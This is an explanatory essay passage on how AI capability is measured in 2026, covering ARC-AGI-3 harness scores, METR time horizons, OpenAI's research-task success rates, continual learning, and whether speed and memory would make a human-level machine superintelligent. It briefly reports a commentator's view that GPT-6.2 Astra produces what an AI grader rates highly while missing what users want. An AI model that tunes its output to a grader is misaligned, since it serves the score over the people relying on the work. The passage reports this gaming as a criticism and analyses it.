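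Whichever harness one prefers, the scores being compared should both come from it. Many people compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on the Standard harness, 62.7 per cent.

With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as calling this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The result is strong evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have memorised, since a player can't look up the rules of an unfamiliar game. But the action count covers only experience within the game, while Chollet's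 formula also counts any practice on similar games that a model had in training.

ARC Prize does not think Astra is an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove a system had reached AGI. Unlike running a small business, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize also designs each new test to expose a gap in what current models can do, so a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed.

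### How METR measures long work

A game of a few hundred moves is still short compared with most jobs. The best-known measure of longer work is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

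METR first pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. According to a blog review of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

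P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half.

A model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes, and it may still fail at shorter tasks. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of 3 hours, 95 per cent on tasks of 38 minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 7 minutes. A 50 per cent chance may be enough for an employer who can check the work and try again, but an employer who can't may need 99 per cent.

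METR's 50 per cent horizon for GPT-4 is about 3.5 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 200 times as long. That model was released in February 2026, less than three years after GPT-4. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, though its 80 per cent horizon was only about 4 hours.

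On this measure, GPT-4 falls far short of a human worker, because almost every job includes tasks that take longer than 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.6 could often complete tasks that would take a programmer more than a day of work, at least when they resembled METR's tasks.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had in early 2026. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR often had to guess how long people would take to complete those. The best models were solving most of the suite, so the results barely distinguished between them. Cotra reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even the lower figure is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon, so the broad comparison holds, but the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

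The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people half an hour are only slightly harder for models than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty climbs again above half an hour. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon is near the bottom of the flat stretch, so the first part of the rise from GPT-4 to the models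 of 2026 was a smaller achievement than METR's chart suggests, and the later part was a larger one.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

A more serious worry is that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, have results that a computer can check. Developers also train models on such tasks, because reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, needs a quick and clear signal of success. It works well for code and mathematics, but much less well for choosing a research topic, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Training and testing therefore tend to cover the same kind of work, so we should expect scores on that work to overstate general ability.

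In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

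The first of these results is less damaging than it sounds because it shows a gap between models and specialists. Most well-educated adults could not design a test that METR's researchers would want to use. The philosophical arguments are closer to an ordinary test of good sense, though it matters who the human scorers were.

A complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI released in November 2026, also concerns judgment. TheZvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If he is right, the model has the fault that tuning to a test would produce. This is one commentator's impression, though he says that most of the feedback he has seen is negative.

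### Paid work

Freelance projects are a natural test because a client has already agreed to pay for the result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 of these projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, and assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent. This contrasts sharply with the exam results of the time, but the figure is from October 2025 and doesn't measure how the models of late 2026 would do.

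The most detailed recent evidence concerns work by the AI companies' own staff, which is also paid and done on a computer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The company measured this itself, and the human times are also estimates, but it had no obvious reason to understate its agents' success.

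The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a training run, 35 per cent at launching one, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Someone who delegates a task therefore has to spend time checking whether the agent succeeded.

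These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. If we take the two groups of tasks as about three and six hours long and fit METR's kind of curve to the October figures, the 50 per cent horizon is a little over two hours and the 80 per cent horizon is roughly a quarter of an hour. The second figure is an extrapolation far below the range of the data, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets a similar result. He estimates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The horizons one would predict from the models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

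Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are those of a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. An hour on METR's scale could then be as little as six minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time. Even if the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold gap would shrink only to about threefold. The rest presumably reflects the messiness of real work. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates somewhat to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. That is fair for the impossible tasks but not for the ambiguous ones, because employees deal with unclear instructions every day, and a system that can't do so lacks an ability most workers have.

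Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. It also reports METR's caution that the underlying index covers work that is easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

Critics are right that benchmark results carry over only partly to real work. They do carry over to some extent, since agents' success on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. An average adult would complete almost none of these tasks. The figures show that the models can't reliably replace expert researchers, but the models could still be better than most people at the same work.

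### Learning that lasts

New employees are often not much use in their first week, but they improve with experience. When a machine gains lasting knowledge or skill from experience after its training has ended, researchers call it continual learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale because their weights stay fixed during use. The two substitutes for continual learning are learning from the prompt and using notes that the harness, the software around the model, saves for later.

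Astra's games show how much the first substitute can do. Within a single run, the model worked out the rules of a game it had never seen and then played more efficiently than most people. It also invented a compact notation to track objects and plans. This is learning by any behavioural standard, and GPT-4 was much less capable of it.

In the same games, Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7 per cent when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.6 per cent, with identical weights, when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised the history. Evidently the notes left out much of what the model had understood, or the model could not make full use of them later. OpenAI's July results for Sol show the same pattern at lower scores. In both cases two features changed at once, so we can't say whether the preserved reasoning or the summaries contributed more.

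All of this is memory within one task. Over months, a worker also learns things that are harder to write down. A copy editor can keep a list of a magazine's rules, and a model with the same list will apply them from the first day. After a year, the editor can also tell when a sentence is wrong for the magazine even though it breaks no rule on the list. A model might approximate this by storing hundreds of edited pages and consulting the most similar ones. It isn't known how well this would work. One test would be to give a model a hundred similar assignments in a row, with corrections after each, and see whether it improves from the first ten to the last ten as much as a person would. The ARC games don't test this, because they measure how quickly a player learns one game, not whether the player gets better over a year of playing.

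Developers update their models often. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a new version may have learned from its predecessor's mistakes. But it learns what its developer has chosen to teach it, for all users at once. The magazine's corrections would help only if they ended up in the training data, whereas a human editor there can learn from them right away.

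## Whether speed and memory would make a human-level machine superintelligent

A machine that matched a competent adult at every cognitive task, including learning a job over several months, could still work much faster than the adult, because electronic components are faster than neurons. It could also know far more than anyone has time to read. Some people conclude that such a machine would effectively be superintelligent. If they are right, anyone who called GPT-4 human-level in 2023 was making a much bolder claim than they probably intended.

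### The argument from speed and memory

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine matches a competent human on cognitive tasks.
2. It works many times faster than a human and recalls far more.
3. Anything that can do whatever a human can do, much faster and with much better recall, outperforms humans almost everywhere.
4. The machine is therefore, in effect, superintelligent.

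The main source on this question is the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a mind that is merely fast as one form of superintelligence. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Speed superintelligence* gives his definition as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but far greater speed. Bostrom contrasts this with quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary, explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. An ape, for example, could not follow a lecture on tax law even with unlimited time.

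Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This is harder to meet than the standard implied by his later term "speed superintelligence", and that term makes the conclusion sound true by definition. To meet the 1998 standard, speed and recall alone would have to make a machine that starts at the level of a competent human better than the leading expert in nearly every field.

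*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, reproduces Bostrom's example of an emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is about right, since a four-hour afternoon at the lower speed would contain more than four and a half years of uninterrupted thought.

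Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, supposes that a computer needs a thousand operations in a row to reproduce each neural spike, which would still make a digital mind 10,000 times faster than ours. Language models run much slower than this hypothetical digital brain. GPT-4 ran on fast chips, but it had to do so much arithmetic for each token that it produced text only a few times faster than a person talks. OpenAI could run many copies at once, which helps when a job divides into separate parts but not when each step depends on the one before.

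### GPT-4 as a counterexample

If GPT-4 matched a competent human, had the necessary speed and memory, and speed and memory make a human-level machine superintelligent, then GPT-4 should have been superintelligent. It plainly was not, since it made mistakes in simple addition and METR puts its time horizon at about three and a half minutes. At least one of those three premises is therefore false.

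Critics such as Marcus can accept all of this and say that GPT-4 was never human-level, but people who called it an AGI have to identify a different mistake in the reasoning.

A few people argue that GPT-4 was already well past human intelligence by an objective measure, meaning one that doesn't favour the things people care about. Developers trained it to predict every token in a text. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, Kenya, predicting "rainy" counted as much in training as predicting "Kenya", although a quiz would ask only about the country. Language models had overtaken people at this kind of prediction years before GPT-4. They conclude that if GPT-4 could rival people on the small set of questions we choose for exams, its total ability must have been much greater than ours.

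Predicting text is a rich task, and there is good reason not to treat human exams as a neutral measure. But the argument only adds to the list of things that GPT-4 did well. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires superiority in practically every field, and AGI requires human-level ability at tasks that humans do. Under either definition, being better than people at predicting text doesn't make up for failing at arithmetic, just as a bat's skill at finding moths by echo doesn't make up for its inability to read.

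Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, gave a more modest defence in his online notes. He called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because he thought it would do almost any short intellectual task as well as a typical well-educated teenager, and often much better. Each adjective removes part of the argument for superintelligence. "Weak" lowers the comparison group to teenagers, and "amnesiac" means that the machine doesn't remember what it has done. "Slow" is more surprising, because GPT-4 could write an essay quickly, but Matuschak thought it was much too slow to play a video game in real time.

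His description is consistent, and it shows how someone can call GPT-4 an AGI without calling it superintelligent. But it relies on a definition that covers only short tasks and leaves out longer work such as a summer job, which a teenager who forgot everything after each conversation could not hold.

A more general objection is that the common definition of AGI requires a machine to do *almost* all the cognitive tasks a human can do, whereas the third premise concerns a machine that can do all of them. Even a few missing tasks may matter a great deal if other work depends on them. A model can therefore be an AGI under a lenient definition without being close to superintelligent.

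If AGI is defined strictly, as matching people at everything, it is much closer to superintelligence. Machines improve unevenly, so by the time a model's weakest ability reaches the human level, its other abilities will probably be far above it. Anyone who uses the strict definition is therefore, in practice, waiting for something close to superintelligence. "Human-level" would be a misleading name for such a machine, though that doesn't make the definition wrong.

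### Whether a faster mind is a better one

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished speed from quality in *Technological Singularity* (1993), two decades before Bostrom's book. He imagines a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and argues that the prisoner, with years to think, would surely find a way out. Vinge calls a mind with this advantage "weakly superhuman". He expects "strong superhumanity" to involve much more than faster thinking, and asks whether a dog whose mind ran at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living.

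Speed surely can't supply an ability that is wholly absent, as the dog example shows, but people can use extra time in ways that dogs can't. A person can write down a partial result, notice that a method has failed, and spend ten years learning the mathematics that a problem requires. The example therefore doesn't show that a human mind would gain nothing from a thousand years of thought.

Vinge gives a better reason for doubt later in the essay, when he discusses immortality. He thinks a mind of fixed capacity could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. If that is right, a mind running a million times faster than ours would reach the same state within days, unless its capacity also grew.

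In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. He defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A merely fast human would not meet this definition. He adds that, beyond a certain point, making brain emulations more accurate would not make them more intelligent. Marcus Hutter also separates speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If a whole simulated society and its surroundings ran faster together, the inhabitants would notice no change in themselves, though the world outside would seem to slow down.

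Chalmers's assumption is harder to maintain if one judges intelligence by behaviour, as he agrees to do for the sake of argument, because behaviour includes when a system acts. Medical advice that arrives after the patient has died is not the same behaviour as advice that arrives in time. One can compare only the content of replies, but that is a choice about how to define intelligence.

An argument from the theory of computation goes further by reducing quality to speed. Anyone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program. If a superintelligent machine is a computer running a program, a person with enough time could reach the same answers by working through the same steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, supports the first part of this argument by arguing that physical machines, however intelligent, can't compute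 anything that can't be computed by a Turing machine, Turing's simple mathematical model of a person following rules on paper. On his account, an intelligent machine can at most solve problems with fewer computing resources.

A person with enough time and memory could in principle do a language model's calculations by hand, but this does little to show that a fast human-level mind would be superintelligent. A model with a trillion weights does roughly two trillion arithmetic operations for each token. At one operation a second, a person would need about 63,000 years to produce the first token of a reply, and a person running a million times faster would still need 23 days. The person would also need the program, which speed alone doesn't provide. Even with the program, they could follow its steps without understanding the answer, like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

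Kenny Easwaran makes a related point in a comment on Daily Nous. On one natural reading of Turing, intelligence is behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, and Easwaran thinks "well suited" presumably includes speed. A universal machine can imitate any other machine, but usually much more slowly, so it may be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates. He adds that this is more plausible if the intelligence lies in the imitated machine's code. His remark supports part of the speed argument by making speed relevant to intelligence, but it also weakens the argument because the code matters too.

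A club chess player with a month for every move would play far better than usual, because they could check variations they normally miss. They might still lose to a world champion who had three minutes, because they wouldn't know which positions to aim for. Extra time improves play, but how much depends on what the player already understands.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence 5* argues that speed and quality have a different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". A fast mind may be unable to solve some problem itself, but it can spend centuries of thought designing a better mind that can. That seems possible, but the human-level machine still isn't superintelligent when it starts work. It might build something that is, if the work needs only thought.

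### Work that waits for the world

Most work depends partly on processes other than thought, such as chemical reactions or deliveries from suppliers. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, therefore doubts that faster thinking would speed up progress very much. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the reading group, he expects slower processes to become the bottleneck almost at once.

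Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a computer will gain from a faster part, makes this exact:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the job that gets faster, k is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and writing and 10 are waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks and writes 1,000 times faster would finish the 90 days of work in about two hours. The experiments would still take 10 days, so the whole project would run about 9.9 times faster. However fast the machine was, the project could not run more than 10 times faster.

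The law also limits the "speed explosion", an idea that Chalmers traces to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1985. Suppose that human-level machines design computer chips, and that each doubling of their speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the speed would become infinite by then if physics allowed it. But if each new chip also takes six calendar months to manufacture, the doublings are always at least six months apart, and the speed does not become infinite after four years.

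A tenfold gain is still very large, and the gain would be much larger in fields that involve almost no waiting, such as pure mathematics. If waiting makes up 1 per cent of a job, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the whole job about 91 times faster. Even in laboratory science, a fast thinker could use the spare time to choose experiments more carefully. If better planning halved the 10 days of experiments in the example, the project would run nearly 20 times faster.

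In conversation, a fast mind would have an advantage that Amdahl's law doesn't capture. The conversation would take as long as before, because the other person sets the pace. But a two-second pause would give a mind running at 10,000 times human speed the equivalent of more than five hours to plan its next sentence, which would probably make it a very good negotiator.

With current models, the slowest part of a task is often a person checking the output. Basil Halperin supervised a model while it moved his playlists, so the job could not take less time than he spent supervising, however quickly the model worked out each step.

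### Many attempts and a way to check them

A fast machine can also use its speed to try the same problem again and again. If each attempt has probability q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

A machine with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Speed is therefore one way to improve the quality of a machine's results, because a machine that can quickly make hundreds of attempts can seem very capable at a problem it would almost always fail on a single try.

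This depends on having a way to recognise a correct answer. Without one, the machine can only pick at random from 300 answers, about three of them right, which gives it the same 1 per cent chance as a single attempt. Even a good checker may not be enough. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and only one in a hundred wrong ones. Of the 300 answers, it will accept about three correct ones and about three wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 50 per cent chance of being right.

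The attempts must also be independent. A 1 per cent success rate could mean that a model has a small chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99. In the second case, it will solve no more problems in 300 attempts than in one. Vinge's dog likewise has no chance on any attempt, so a thousand years of attempts wouldn't help. And if the chance per attempt is one in a million, the machine needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, so a thousandfold increase in speed wouldn't be enough by itself.

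Speed therefore helps most where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming, formal mathematics and games. It helps much less with choosing a career or judging a novel.

### Three kinds of memory

"Recalls far more" runs together three abilities that usually occur together in people and come apart in language models.

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and keeps in its weights. Even GPT-4 knew far more facts than any individual, so the second premise was true of it in this respect. But a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it when it is needed. In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) allows that a machine might be superintelligent because it had a huge memory with an efficient and reliable way to index and retrieve what it held. He thinks raw speed matters less, since engineers can always add more processors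 in parallel, and he finds it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in intelligence. GPT-4 had a huge memory but did not retrieve facts from it reliably, as its invented citations showed.

Working context is the text that a model can take into account at once. The standard version of GPT-4 at its release could take in roughly 6,000 words, whereas people can hold only about four or five items in mind. The model's advantage is smaller when it is compared, more fairly, with a person who has the same pages on the desk. GPT-4's low score for working memory also suggests that a model can have text in its context without using it well.

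Lasting new memory is what a system retains from its experience after training. GPT-4 had none, so the second premise was false for that model.

This last gap also limits the advantage of speed, because a system without lasting memory can't accumulate the results of its faster thinking. A mind that thinks in words at the rate people speak, about 200 a minute, and can hold only 6,000 of them would fill its memory in half an hour and then have to start discarding its earlier thoughts. If it ran 10,000 times faster, it would fill its memory in a fifth of a second. Its working day would then contain years of thought, but no line of thought could last longer than half an hour of its own time unless the mind could summarise and store its results. Bostrom's emulation avoids the problem because it would have a person's ability to form memories.

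The models of late 2026 can take in much more text than GPT-4 could, and their harnesses can summarise a long history, so they can sustain a line of thought for much longer. The speed argument is therefore stronger for them. It would be stronger still for a machine that could learn continually and share what it learned. *Superintelligence 5* notes that some digital minds might pool their memories, so that a thousand copies could each work for a week and then all know the results.

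### How definitions treat time

Whether a faster machine counts as more intelligent depends on the definition. Speed doesn't affect the score in Legg and Hutter's formula, because time is measured in steps rather than seconds and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. One could make speed matter by using environments that keep changing while the agent is thinking, so that delays would reduce its reward. Drivers, surgeons and people in conversation face environments like this.

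Muehlhauser (2012) uses a definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky that does take account of time. It defines intelligence as optimisation power, which is an agent's ability to bring about the outcomes it prefers, divided by the resources used. If two agents have equal optimisation power but one needs much more computing time, that one is less intelligent. A program finishes sooner on a faster chip but carries out just as many operations, so by this definition it becomes more intelligent only if the resource counted is time rather than computation.

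The tests people cite in the AGI dispute also differ on this point. The table gives the likely effect of running the same machine 1,000 times faster.

| Measure | Effect of the extra speed |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | None, because it counts steps |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None, because it counts actions |
| METR's time horizon | None directly, because it uses the time that people take |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | At most 7 extra points out of 100 for GPT-5, which had 3 of the 10 points for speed |
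| Turing test | Possibly a lower score, unless someone delays the replies |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably an advantage, since faster work is usually worth more |

Of these measures, perhaps only OpenAI's charter would allow a machine to score as superhuman through speed alone. An employer would pay for a system that did a month of ordinary accounting in a minute, even if each entry was no better than an accountant's. So the claim that a human-level machine would be "in effect" superintelligent is most plausible if we measure how much work it finishes by a deadline, and much less plausible if we measure the hardest problem it can solve.

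### Why models that know so much discovered so little

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models, which had memorised an enormous share of human knowledge, had not connected any of it to make a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much medicine would notice that a treatment for one illness might work for another.

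The information scientist Don Swanson found such a connection in 1986, between two groups of medical papers that hardly referred to each other. One group linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to unusually thick blood, and the other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's without doing an experiment. Someone who remembered both groups of papers needed only to put them together to reach the same idea.

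Patel's question is a problem for the view that GPT-4 was a human-level mind with superhuman recall, but a lack of insight isn't the only possible explanation. GPT-4 worked only when somebody asked it something, and it could use a fact in its weights only if the prompt brought it up. People make some of their connections while idly thinking about what they read last week, which GPT-4 could not do. A model might also have suggested a good treatment to a user who could not test it. Medical trials take years, so a bottleneck of the kind Kelly describes could hide a good idea for a long time.

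Discoveries do not necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of thinking. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. He blamed the way science is organised, since no one can read or even notice most of what other scientists write. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought scientists had already done the easy experiments. After each of his own, the next had to be much harder. A single mind that could read everything would have a great advantage if the first reader is right, but would run into the same difficulty as everyone else if the second is. The figures are the first reader's own count, so they are weak evidence for either view.

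By late 2026, "so little" was no longer a fair description, at least in mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had also produced the company's proposed Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but it is not evidence that the theorem is important.

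If each manuscript would have taken a mathematician three months, which is only a guess, the collection represents about 180 years of work. We would expect that much output from a speed superintelligence in a single field, whether or not a good mathematician with enough time could have found every proof. We would also expect it from repeated attempts, because formal proofs can be checked unusually well and there are no experiments to wait for. The results came from a different model, so they don't show that Astra could do the same, and they are even weaker evidence about GPT-4.

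The evidence from biology is more doubtful. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that researchers in Copenhagen say they had already studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. If they are right, Claude may have been a useful collaborator, but it did not do what Patel asked about, which was to find something new by connecting facts it already knew.
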